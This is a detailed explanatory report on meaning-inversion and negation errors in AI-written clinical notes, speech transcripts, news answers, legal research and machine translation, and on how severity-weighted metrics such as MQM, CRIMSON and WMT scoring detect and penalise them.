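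|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | States something that nobody mentioned |
| Negation | 56 | Denies a clinically relevant fact |
| Context | 33 | Mixes up separate topics, such as hazards at home and at work |
| Causality | 20 | Links two things that the doctor didn't link, such as chest pain and stress |

That is one negation error in every 232 sentences, or about one for every eight notes.

Asgari and colleagues published two examples of negation errors. One note recorded "No other significant symptoms" for a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot. Another stated that a patient had never had surgery or been in hospital, although she had needed care for a peanut allergy. In both, the model seems to have missed a detail and then written a general denial that contradicted it, which makes the error an inversion rather than an omission. Medical notes are full of such denials, so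 a model that imitates their style has many chances to make this mistake.

The 56 may not include every inversion. Both published examples turn something the patient reported into a denial, but if a note recorded a symptom the patient had denied, a reviewer could reasonably have called it a fabrication instead. Some fabrications are also denials. One note stated that the patient had no stiffness in the joints, when the consultation had covered only the neck. This contradicts nothing in the transcript, but a doctor reading the note would think that someone had asked about the other joints.

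### Are negation errors worse than the others?

The reviewers marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrected it. This allows a comparison between hallucinations and omissions:

| | Sentences | Average per 100 notes | Share that were major | Number that were major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 42 | 44% | 84 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 380 | 16.7% | 286 |

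A hallucination was 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major, which supports giving it more weight. But omissions were nine times as common, so the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Even if all 56 negation errors were major, major omissions would outnumber them by five to one. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in medical advice, where omissions caused most of the severe errors.

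It is harder to tell whether a negation error is worse than a fabrication. Asgari and colleagues call negations the most concerning type because they appeared mostly in the plan, the part of the note that sets out next steps for colleagues and patients, and because a reader who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true. These are good reasons to expect more harm, but they aren't a measurement of it. The overall figures are consistent with anywhere from none to all of the 56 negations being major errors.

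Asgari and colleagues also rate errors for risk, but their scale combines an error's severity with its frequency. An error that could kill one patient but occurs in under 1% of notes scores 2 out of 5, the same as an error that does minor, short-lived harm and occurs in 10% to 60% of notes. This is a sensible way to decide which problem to fix first, but it can hide rare, serious errors, which inversions are supposed to be. A direct test would compare the severity of negations, fabrications and omissions separately from their frequency, and would need many more than 56 negation errors.

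The overall rates also combine results from good and bad prompts. In one round, the model first broke the transcript into a list of separate facts and then wrote the note from the list. That round produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Splitting up the conversation may have removed context the model needed, such as the doctor's question that gives a patient's "no" its meaning, though Asgari and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

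The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models probably make fewer errors. Most of the rounds drew on the same small set of mock consultations, which were likely tidier than real ones. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes this kind of software, and used the results to choose prompts for its product. The company paid volunteer doctors £5 a note to do the checking, but its own senior clinicians made the final decisions. The low error rates would be more convincing if outsiders had made them.

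### Telling the model to record what the patient denied

Leaving out a negative finding can matter as much as reversing it. The reviewers counted a missing statement that a patient had no allergies as a major omission, because the next doctor can't tell whether the patient has none or nobody asked. Asgari and colleagues therefore added an instruction to include all important negations, such as "the patient has no fever", along with all positive findings.

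The notes improved when the new prompt replaced an earlier one:

| | Earlier prompt | Prompt with the instruction on negations |
|---|---|---|
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 |
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 7 |

In a second series of prompts, which produced notes in a fixed format for electronic records, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and hallucinations from 4 to 3.

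These results don't show the effect of the instruction alone. The new prompt in the first comparison also had a different template, let the model mark a problem's status as unknown, and required it to preserve quantities and always state whether the patient had allergies. It dropped a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death. The later prompts in the second series changed several things too.

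The instruction was specifically to include denials, so it probably reduced the number left out. Its effect on reversed denials is less certain. A note with more denials has more chances to get one wrong, and Asgari and colleagues don't report negation errors separately for each prompt. The rise in minor hallucinations from 5 to 7 is too small to show whether reversals increased. A fair test would add only that instruction and count both missing and reversed denials.

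### Why other studies give such different rates

Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, compared notes from eight language models with clinicians' notes on the same consultations. They broke each note into small facts and matched the facts across the two sets. The models' contradiction rates ranged from 6.2% to 7.9%, and their omission rates from 8.5% to 24.0%. The contradiction rates are far above the 0.43% of sentences that Asgari and colleagues labelled as negations, but the figures are not directly comparable. A contradiction can be a wrong dose or date as well as a reversal, and a sentence can contain several facts.

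The comparison with clinicians' notes may also have raised the rate, because those notes contain mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) audited clinicians' notes from two public collections against the transcripts. All 53 notes from PriMock, the collection that Asgari and colleagues mainly used, had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7. All 45 notes from the other collection also had at least one, with an average of 7.1. The audit is strict because it expects notes to include facts established in the transcript, and a good short note leaves some of them out. But if a clinician's note is wrong about whether a patient smokes, a model that gets this right will appear to contradict the note.

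When a model's note contained a fact that the clinician's note lacked, Latif and colleagues checked the transcript and found support for 92% of those facts. They describe this check only for added facts, so some of the contradictions may be errors in the clinicians' notes rather than the model's. Asgari and colleagues avoided this problem by checking everything against the transcript.

Clinicians make the same kinds of errors, so a note that reverses the meaning doesn't by itself prove that the software is worse than the doctor it replaces. In the round where clinicians wrote the notes, Asgari and colleagues found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than in the model's notes.

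The definition of a hallucination affects the measured rate even more than the choice of reference does. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at the medical software company Augnito had a language model check AI-written notes for 100 consultations under two sets of rules. The first counted any claim that nobody had stated explicitly as a hallucination, even a diagnosis that followed from the symptoms. The second allowed reasonable medical inferences. The average hallucination rate fell from 35.2% under the first to 9.1% under the second, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found.

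A claim that contradicts the transcript is an error under both sets of rules, which should make inversions easier to count consistently than other hallucinations. But a scheme can still put inversions in different categories. The Augnito scheme uses the label "contradiction" for a note that links a patient's illness to alcohol when the patient denies drinking, but "speculation" for a note that records a family history of diabetes when the patient reported no family history. Both notes assert what the patient denied, so a count of contradictions alone would miss the second.

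Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025) classify errors differently. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, they put facts that a hospital summary contradicts in the same category as facts it merely distorts, and they count an omission that alters the meaning as a hallucination. Adding counts from such different schemes would not give a meaningful rate of inversion.

Some contradictions occur within a single note. Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, collected clinicians' comments on notes from older models and found 25 contradictions. One note recorded both no family history of bowel issues and a father with colon cancer. A careful reader can see that one of these must be wrong, which makes this error less dangerous than a reversal consistent with the rest of the note. In four other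 cases, a patient corrected herself during the consultation but the note didn't reflect the correction, and nothing in the note would alert a reader to the error.

### The same consultation with and without noise

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the transcript itself is wrong. They used about 52 hours of recordings from 272 simulated consultations, like those medical schools use as exams. They mixed noise into each recording and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same system, in which Whisper, a speech recogniser, produced the transcript and a Qwen3 language model turned it into a structured note that included how urgently the patient needed care.

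The two types of noise were steady noise, recorded in an office, a cafeteria and traffic, and other people talking. Each came at three volumes, measured as the ratio of speech to noise in decibels (dB). At 15 dB, the speech is about 32 times as powerful as the noise, and at 5 dB about three times.

Jiang and colleagues published examples of what noise can do to a transcript:

- A patient who didn't see a "larger circular rash" became one who did.
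- A patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless could manage only three or four steps.
- Pain that had lasted two hours had lasted two days.
- A patient with an aching ankle appeared to take metformin, a diabetes drug that the patient had never mentioned.

Only the first is an inversion, but the others could be just as harmful. A doctor who thinks severe pain started two days ago instead of two hours ago may treat an emergency as something that can wait.

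Jiang and colleagues define the negation error rate as the share of consultations in which at least one clinically relevant item has the wrong status in the transcript, such as "fever" where the patient said "no fever". A consultation with one reversed symptom therefore counts the same as one with ten.

To measure safety, they had GPT-5.2 list the clinical facts in the human transcripts, and physicians corrected the lists. GPT-5.2 then graded each note against its list from 1 to 5. A note was unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, meaning that it had at least one major error that could plausibly increase the risk to the patient. These are the results for steady noise:

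| | Word error rate | Consultations with a negation error | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 16.5% | 19.1% | 13.6% |
| Quiet noise (15 dB) | 17.3% | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| Medium noise (10 dB) | 18.0% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Loud noise (5 dB) | 20.6% | 39.7% | 40.4% |

Quiet noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the share of unsafe notes, so judging the system by its word error rate would have suggested that the noise hardly mattered. Background speech did far more damage. Depending on its volume, 35% to 51% of consultations had a negation error, and 67% to 92% of the notes were unsafe.

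The recogniser also made negation errors in about one in five consultations without any added noise. This is the clearest sign in the study that reversals are a routine problem for transcription. However, the word error rate on these clean recordings was 16.5%, so a better recogniser might make far fewer negation errors.

### Did lost negations make the notes unsafe?

The design gives good evidence that noise causes unsafe notes. Each consultation serves as its own comparison, so differences between patients can't explain the result, and the language model had the same settings every time.

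Jiang and colleagues suggest that the failures are consistent with the loss of important cues such as negations, but their figures for quiet noise point to other causes. Unsafe notes rose from 37 to 74, while consultations with a negation error rose only from 52 to 55 (19.1% to 20.2%). That small increase can't account for the 37 additional unsafe notes.

This arithmetic could miss some reversals, because the rate doesn't rise when noise reverses a second statement in a consultation that already had one reversal, or when it removes a reversal from one consultation and adds one to another. But the rest of the table doesn't fit a simple link either. Between quiet and medium noise, 16 more consultations had a negation error, but four fewer notes were unsafe. Both rates rise when the noise gets loud, but the word error rate is also highest then, so other mistakes could be responsible.

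The same hidden changes may explain why, under quiet noise, a small increase in word errors came with so many new factual errors in the notes, about 273 for every 100 extra word errors. The word error rate reflects only the net change, so if noise corrects "the" and garbles "two hours", the rate stays the same while the note gets worse.

A better test would have researchers change only the negations. They could take the clean transcripts, reverse the statements that the noise had reversed, and generate the notes again. If most of the unsafe notes reappeared, negation would be the main cause. Researchers could also restore the lost negations in the noisy transcripts and count how many notes became safe.

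Latif and colleagues did something similar by deliberately inserting errors into transcripts. Models recovered from 38.6% of the errors because the conversation contained the same information elsewhere. Reversed negations and confusions between similar-sounding medical terms were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation corrected them. A doctor who repeats an important answer aloud, as in "so you've had no chest pain at all", probably gives the software a second chance to record it correctly.

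### Requiring a quotation for each claim

Jiang and colleagues also tested a safeguard under the loudest noise. It has three steps:

1. The language model drafts the note and attaches an exact quotation from the transcript to each field that matters for safety.
2. The same model, in a second role, checks the draft against the transcript and removes anything unsupported.
3. A simple program discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the transcript, and blanks important fields that have no quotation left.

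The last step leaves a gap when the evidence is missing, which is usually the less harmful mistake in the aspirin example. The share of unsafe notes fell from 40.4% to 33.5% with steady noise and from 91.5% to 71.0% with background speech. The improvement is worthwhile, but many notes were still unsafe even with steady noise, and the safeguard makes the notes somewhat less complete.

For inversions, the safeguard has a more basic weakness, because it compares the note with the transcript and not with the recording. If the recogniser drops "don't", the transcript reads "I see that larger circular rash", and the reversed symptom passes the check with a quotation to support it. The safeguard can remove claims that the language model invents, and the quotation helps a doctor notice when the model has misread a correct transcript. Catching a reversal by the recogniser requires a check against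 the audio or a doctor who remembers what the patient said.

### News and legal research

Outside medicine, the best-known audits give overall error rates and include reversals as individual examples. In February 2025, the BBC published a test in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news with access to its website. Its journalists judged that 51% of the answers had significant problems of some kind, and that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors.

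One of those errors was nearly a full reversal. According to Gemini, Britain's National Health Service advises people not to start vaping and recommends that smokers use other methods to quit. The health service does discourage non-smokers from vaping, but it recommends vaping to smokers as a way to quit. Gemini applied the advice for non-smokers to smokers as well. A smoker who trusted the answer could give up on a method that the health service supports, and the accurate half of the answer makes the other half more believable.

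A larger audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, published in October 2025, covered about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. It found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and major accuracy problems in 20%. The accuracy problems include outdated information and invented details as well as reversals, so at most 20% of the answers contained a serious inversion, and probably far fewer.

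Lawyers face a similar problem when software summarises the law. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search real legal documents before answering. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so this figure too covers much more than reversals.

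A Westlaw tool claimed that the federal bankruptcy rules describe a certain deadline as jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to hear a claim filed after it. The rules contain no such statement, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that a closely related deadline was not jurisdictional. A lawyer who believed the tool might tell a client that a late claim was hopeless when a court could still hear it.

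## Scoring errors by severity

An audit that reports only the share of wrong answers counts a misdated event and a reversed piece of medical advice as one error each. A severity-weighted score instead gives each error points according to how much harm it could do, and adds up the points. The best-known system for doing this, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), comes from translation. A rater works in five steps:

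1. Mark each error span, meaning the words that are wrong.
2. Label the error's type, such as mistranslation or punctuation.
3. Label its severity as neutral, minor, major or critical.
4. Multiply the number of errors of each kind by a weight for the type and a multiplier for the severity, and add up the results.
5. Divide by the length of the text, so that long and short texts can be compared.

As a formula:

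penalty per word = Σ (number of errors × type weight × severity multiplier) / number of words

*Preliminary Stage*, a guide to setting up an MQM evaluation, gives default multipliers of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for the four severity levels. Every error type has a weight of 1 unless the evaluator changes it.

An evaluator can give inversions special weight by relying on raters to mark the dangerous ones critical or by raising the type weight for reversed polarity. With a type weight of 4, a critical inversion would carry a penalty of 100 points instead of 25, but a minor one such as "Please hesitate to call us" would also be penalized four times as much as any other minor error.

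### The multiplier decides which system wins

Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 words. System A makes 30 minor errors. System B makes five minor errors and one critical error, a reversed drug instruction. Which system scores better depends on the multipliers assigned to minor and critical errors.

The European Parliament uses a multiplier of 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for one that makes the text unfit for use. The translation conference WMT uses much flatter multipliers. Its evaluation competition rules (WMT, 2025) count a minor error as 1 and a major or critical error as 5. The table shows the totals, with every error type weighted equally.

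| Scheme | Minor error | Critical error | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 30 | 6 | B |
| WMT, 2025 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 10 | B |
| MQM defaults | 1 | 25 | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| European Parliament | 50 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,750 | A |

The ratio between the multipliers for critical and minor errors is the number of minor errors an evaluator would accept to avoid one critical error. System A makes one fewer critical error than system B but 25 more minor errors, so it scores better whenever the ratio is above 25.

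Choosing the ratio is a value judgement. Evidence about the consequences of errors can inform it, but studying the translations alone cannot settle it. A ratio of 25 is probably too high for a holiday brochure, but it is too low for discharge sheets if an unnoticed inversion on one does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary phone call and a misspelling does less harm than the call.

### What the translation competitions reward

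WMT's 2025 rules also give an untranslated segment a fixed score of −25, while a translation that reverses a drug instruction but is otherwise perfect scores −5. So unless a doubtful draft's errors total 25 points or more, a system scores higher by printing it than by leaving a gap, even if the draft is certain to reverse the instruction. In the aspirin example, leaving a gap was the better choice. WMT designed its scores to compare general translation quality, and for that purpose the rule isn't a mistake. But a developer who tunes a medical translator to score well would be training it to guess when it is unsure.

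For 13 of the 15 language pairs in the 2025 competition, raters used a simpler method called Error Span Annotation instead of these multipliers. They marked major and minor errors and then scored the whole segment from 0 to 100, so each rater decided how much a reversed instruction should lower the score.

Systems in the 2025 competition also had to find the error spans and label their severity. WMT (2025) defined a minor error as one that doesn't affect meaning or usability, and a major error as one that does but leaves the text usable. The main measure was a severity-weighted F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors that the system flags). Because of the weighting, missing a major error lowers the score more than missing a minor one. An inversion is at least a major error under these definitions, but so is a mistranslation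 that slightly changes the meaning.

The 2026 competition kept the two levels and added a task in which systems identify segments with no errors, so that people can publish them without further checks. Systems only have to answer yes or no (WMT, 2026). This is a cautious way to use an automatic evaluator, because any doubtful segment goes to a person. But the scoring treats passing a reversed instruction the same as passing a misplaced comma. The competition also invites people to submit challenge sets, which are examples built to fool the evaluators. A challenge set of reversed prohibitions would show which evaluators penalise them.

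Some researchers think two levels are too few. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, add up severity scores from 1 to 5. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an entry in this year's competition, does the same with scores from 1 to 4. These scales describe errors in more detail, but they don't give the worst errors much more weight. If every minor error scores 1 and the critical error gets the highest value, system B beats system A with an error score of 10 against 30 on the first scale and 9 against 30 on the second.

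*Beyond Prompts* (2026) avoids choosing a multiplier by reporting recall and precision separately for errors rated 4 or 5. Readers can then see how many severe errors an evaluator misses, regardless of how it handles less severe ones.

### How well systems find critical errors

A multiplier has no effect on an error that nobody finds. If an evaluator catches half of all critical errors, a multiplier of 25 adds only 12.5 points per critical error on average.

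The 2021 WMT competition on critical errors directly tested how well systems detect them, with reversed polarity as one of five error categories. It used English Wikipedia comments machine-translated into four languages. Three people labelled each translation, and the majority decided whether it contained a critical error.

The organisers scored systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. If 280 of 1,000 translations contain a critical error, a detector that catches 168 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 720 scores about 0.51.

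Jiang, Li and Specia (2021), in *ICL's Submission to the WMT21 Critical Error Detection Shared Task*, describe an entry that came second in three of the four languages:

| Translated from English into | Training sentences with a critical error | Baseline score | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 28% | 0.397 | 0.498 |
| Czech | 17% | 0.388 | 0.473 |
| Japanese | 9% | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Chinese | 16% | 0.187 | 0.305 |

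One of the better systems of 2021 would have missed many critical errors. The scores don't measure how many reversals it caught. To help it detect them, the team added a sentiment label that marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. In tests on separate data, the label raised the average score from 0.262 to 0.276 for Chinese and changed it by 0.002 for German and Japanese. Sentiment is a poor substitute for polarity, though, since "Take aspirin" and "Do not take aspirin" are both neutral in tone.

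Finding the exact words that cause a critical error is harder still. Jung, Eo and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Localization of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, trained models to do this, mostly using major errors from WMT data as a substitute for critical ones. Their method reached an F1 score of 0.70 for English to Russian and between 0.40 and 0.43 for three other language pairs. GPT-4, at its best, scored between 0.09 and 0.22 on the WMT data and 0.43 on a Korean set. GPT-4 had also labelled the erroneous words in the Korean set, which may have raised its score there.

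Newer models have reduced this problem but not solved it. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, finetuned Google's open model Gemma 3 to list error spans with their severity and type. The model also quotes the words around each error, because a word such as "not" may appear several times in a paragraph. The finetuned model did about as well as an established system of a different design.

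*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025), which reviewed all of that year's entries, concluded that detecting errors accurately and balancing precision and recall were still challenges. Large language models were good at ranking whole translation systems, but older metrics that compare output with a human translation did better on single segments. An inversion has to be caught in a single segment, so ranking systems well is weak evidence that an evaluator would catch one.

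Knight et al. (2025), in *Practical Perspectives on Black-Box Critical Error Detection for Machine Translation*, argue for a yes-or-no label on whether a translation changes the original meaning, because a quality score is hard to act on. A hospital can send every flagged sheet to a translator, but would have to decide what to do with a score of 83. None of these results since 2021 separates polarity errors from other serious errors, so we don't know whether systems have become better at detecting reversals.

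### Severity in radiology reports

Researchers who evaluate AI-written reports on chest X-rays have gone furthest in tying severity to consequences. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, have GPT-5.2 list the abnormal findings in an AI-written report and in a radiologist's report on the same image. It gives each finding a weight:

- 1 if it is urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that puts pressure on the heart)
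- 0.5 if it isn't urgent but changes the patient's care, such as a lung nodule
- 0.25 if it needs no action but is worth recording
- 0 if it is harmless or expected

The weights depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta counts for nothing in a 75-year-old but may count 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

Let W be the total weight of the findings in the radiologist's report, C the credit for findings the AI got right, and F the total weight of findings it invented. The score is (C − F) / W if that is zero or more. Otherwise it is −A / (1 + A), where A = F − C, so it stays above −1. A perfect report scores 1. A score of 0 means the AI's report is no more useful than one saying everything is normal.

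CRIMSON ignores normal findings, because radiologists differ in which ones they mention. A flipped negation therefore shows up as an invented finding or a missing one. Two examples show the effect:

- The radiologist reports a nodule and no pneumothorax. The AI reports the nodule and a tension pneumothorax. C is 0.5, F is 1 and W is 0.5, so the score is −0.5 / 1.5, or −0.33.
- The radiologist reports a nodule and a tension pneumothorax. The AI reports the nodule and writes "no pneumothorax". C is 0.5, F is 0 and W is 1.5, so the score is 0.33.

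In the second example, the AI would also score 0.33 if it didn't mention the pneumothorax at all, so the score gives a denial no more weight than an omission. This is reasonable in radiology, where a reader will usually take silence about a collapsed lung to mean that there isn't one. The gap between the two examples is harder to defend. The false pneumothorax gets a lower score than the missed one, even though a missed tension pneumothorax can kill and a falsely reported one will often prompt someone to look at the image again.

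Other reversals carry a smaller penalty. If the AI finds the right abnormality but puts it on the wrong side, or writes that it has worsened when it has improved, the report loses only part of the credit for that finding. A significant error of this kind reduces the credit for a finding of weight w to w × w / (w + 0.5), so an urgent finding on the wrong side keeps two thirds of its credit. Baharoon and colleagues reason that the report still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This reasoning assumes that a radiologist checks the image before anyone treats the patient.

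To test the weights, Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON with six radiologists' counts of significant errors in 50 cases. They used Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two methods rank the reports, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. Adding up errors without weights gave a τ of 0.72 to 0.74 across four sets of AI reports. Weighting the errors by severity raised τ to between 0.77 and 0.80. The improvement appeared in all four sets, but it was modest and the margins of error overlapped.

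Three radiologists also rated the overall quality of the reports in another 100 pairs, and CRIMSON matched their preferences better than any other metric tested. When GPT-5.2 and a radiologist found the same error, they gave it the same severity level 75% to 82% of the time.

### Do the metrics notice a flipped "no"?

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests negation separately, as one of 12 aspects. A language model rewrote parts of radiology reports in 400 ways, half harmful and half harmless, and clinicians checked the results. In a harmful example, "No evidence of pneumothorax" becomes "Pneumothorax is present". In a harmless one, "No pleural effusion is seen" becomes "There is no definite pleural effusion".

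A good metric should score the harmful changes much lower. These are the average scores out of 100 for the negation examples:

| Metric | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 83 | 25 |
| BERTScore | 98 | 89 |
| GREEN | 81 | 83 |
| CheXbert | 69 | 84 |

BLEU and BERTScore ranked the two kinds in the wrong order. GREEN, which uses a language model to count clinical errors, barely separated them. CheXbert did best because it records whether each of 14 conditions is present or absent, so it responds directly to reversals, but it can't detect a reversal about anything outside that list.

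The test was difficult for metrics that compare wording because Li and colleagues kept plenty of unchanged text around the harmful changes and cut much of it from around the harmless ones. They did this to stop metrics from giving high scores for overall similarity. Each figure also rests on only ten pairs. The test shows that wording can badly mislead a metric, but not how often this would happen with ordinary reports.

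Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, used the same 400 pairs to test language models as judges. The models marked each difference as critical, significant or insignificant. The researchers measured how many of the 200 harmful changes each model flagged as critical or significant, and how many of the 200 harmless ones it accepted. For metrics that give a numeric score, they chose the cutoff that balanced these two counts.

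| Evaluator | Harmful changes flagged | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 24% | 24% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON (small finetuned version) | 75% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84% |

Most of the language models caught nearly every harmful change but also objected to many harmless ones. If inversions carry a heavy penalty, a judge like GPT-5.1 would apply it to reports that merely use different words. Asking the models to mark the differences before judging severity didn't reliably help. It raised the share of harmless changes that GPT-5.1 accepted from 42.5% to 69.5%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84% to 51%. Newer models may do better.

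The percentages combine all 12 aspects. Lu and colleagues note that the models detected explicit problems such as negation and location more often than subtle ones such as terminology. They reserved "critical" for reports that contradict themselves, so their prompt would class a flipped "no pneumothorax" as only "significant". Both labels count as harmful in the results, but "critical" can mean different things in different scoring systems.

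### Severity in speech transcripts

The word error rate doesn't reflect severity at all. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, measured how far this and other metrics are from clinical judgement. They took 298 patient remarks that speech recognisers had transcribed wrongly, from 21 real calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations with a general practitioner. Two eye doctors compared each transcript with what the patient had said and rated the error:

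- 0 if it didn't change their understanding of the patient's condition
- 1 if it did, with minimal clinical impact
- 2 if it did, with significant clinical impact

The table shows how closely several metrics followed these ratings, measured by Kendall's τ and ignoring its sign.

| Metric | τ |
|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0.21 |
| Word error rate with extra weight for important words | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 |
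| BLEURT | 0.37 |
| Best entailment model | 0.42 |

Giving important words more weight barely helped. The entailment models' scores correlated best with the doctors' ratings, probably because these models check for contradictions, but even that correlation was only moderate.

In one case, a doctor asked a patient with breathing difficulties about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient confirmed a feeling in the lips but answered "Not throat", which the recogniser transcribed as "not so". The transcript no longer rules out a closing throat, a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction, and the doctors rated the error 2. In another case, the recogniser replaced "been feeling fine" with "it's sitting fine", and the doctors rated that error 0. All 28 metrics scored the first transcript as better than the second.

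Ellis and colleagues then built a judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions in response to its mistakes on 218 training examples, and kept versions that earned more points on 30 other examples. The points came from a cost matrix:

| Doctors' rating | Judge says 0 | Judge says 1 | Judge says 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
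| 2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The lowest value, −1.2, is for calling a significant error harmless. This penalty is only slightly larger than the one for the opposite mistake, though Ellis and colleagues describe it as heavy. Suppose the judge gives an error a one in three chance of deserving a 2, and otherwise a 0. Answering 0 earns (2/3) × 1.2 − (1/3) × 1.2, or 0.40 points on average, while answering 1 earns about 0.33 and answering 2 loses about 0.17. The judge therefore scores highest by calling the error harmless. If it treated missed errors as 100 times as bad as false alarms, it would raise an alarm at a probability of about 1%, by the threshold rule from the aspirin example.

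On 50 examples held back for testing, the judge agreed with the doctors' final ratings 90% of the time. The two doctors' first ratings matched the final ones 94% and 80% of the time, but these figures are inflated because the doctors settled the final ratings between themselves. With only 50 examples, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%.

The judge's finished instructions place negation errors in the most severe class, with wrong doses and wrong body parts. This rule is based on error type, and it conflicts with the guidance the doctors received. In one of their practice examples, a patient says "i don't vape or anything" and the transcript reads "vape anything". The guidance rates this reversal 1 because it is unlikely to affect the patient's care, but a judge that follows its instructions literally would rate it 2.

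### When raters disagree about severity

A severity-weighted score is only as reliable as the severity labels. Ellis and colleagues' two doctors gave the same rating to 79% of the errors, but most errors were harmless, so they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this by dividing the raters' improvement over chance by the maximum possible improvement. Here it is (0.79 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.54, which is moderate agreement. Most of the disagreements were between 0 and 1, which matter less for safety than disagreements about a 2.

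Radiologists differ more in how they count errors. Li and colleagues compared the counts of six radiologists, in six error categories, from the dataset later used to test CRIMSON. Depending on the category, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and was never above 0.32 for insignificant ones. Averaging over all six radiologists gives a steadier figure, but a score based on one radiologist's labels could easily change with another's.

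The time raters spend also matters. Popov and colleagues had 13 professional translators re-evaluate English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT competition. WMT's raters had spent a median of 34 seconds per segment and found 0.65 errors per segment, while the professionals spent more than six minutes and found 4.66. Major errors differed by a similar proportion, at 0.22 and 1.74 per segment. A human translation ranked first of eight on the original error counts and third on the professionals' counts.

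Severity weights are still useful despite these problems, since treating every error alike is also a judgement about severity, and a worse one. But the problems suggest recording whether an error reversed the meaning separately from how much harm it could do. Two raters may disagree about how dangerous "vape anything" is while agreeing that the patient said the opposite.

### Reporting inversions separately

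Even when every error is labelled correctly, a system that makes rare critical errors can have the better average score. Suppose system C makes 20 minor errors per 1,000 words and one critical inversion per 10,000 words, while system D makes 24 minor errors per 1,000 words and no inversions. With a multiplier of 25, system C's penalty is 20 + 2.5, or 22.5 points per 1,000 words, and system D's is 24. System C scores better, but a hospital that uses it to translate a million words a year will send out about 100 critical inversions. The multiplier would have to exceed 40 for system D to score better.

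Raising the multiplier until the rare errors dominate makes the score depend heavily on chance. A test of 10,000 words may contain one inversion or none by luck, and that difference would change the score by the full value of the multiplier. It is better to report the number of inversions and the sample size alongside the weighted score. Slator reports that the MQM Council, which maintains the framework, recommends statistical quality control for small samples, the kind of method a factory uses to judge a batch from a few items.

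If a test finds no inversions in n sentences, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that the inversion rate is at most about 3/n. A system that inverts a share p of its sentences has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of producing no inversions in n sentences. When p is small, that chance is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

| Sentences checked, with no inversions found | Highest plausible rate |
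|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit can be uncomfortably high. A test of 3,000 sentences that finds no inversions is still consistent with a rate of one in 1,000, so a hospital that sends out 100,000 translated sentences a year could be sending out 100 with their meaning reversed. If the test finds one inversion, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of sentences tested.

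The rule assumes that reviewers catch every inversion. If they catch only a share s, the limit becomes 3 / (n × s). WMT's raters found about one major error for every eight that the professional translators found. If reviewers caught only one inversion in eight, finding none in 3,000 sentences would show only that the inversion rate was below about 0.8%. Inversions may be easier to spot than other major errors. A team can measure the share its reviewers catch by planting some in the sample and counting how many they find.

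The sample also has to resemble the text the system will handle. News articles contain few instructions to stop taking a drug, so a translator could make no meaning-inverting errors in a test of 3,000 news sentences and still reverse one in 50 of those instructions.

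## Training models to make fewer inversions

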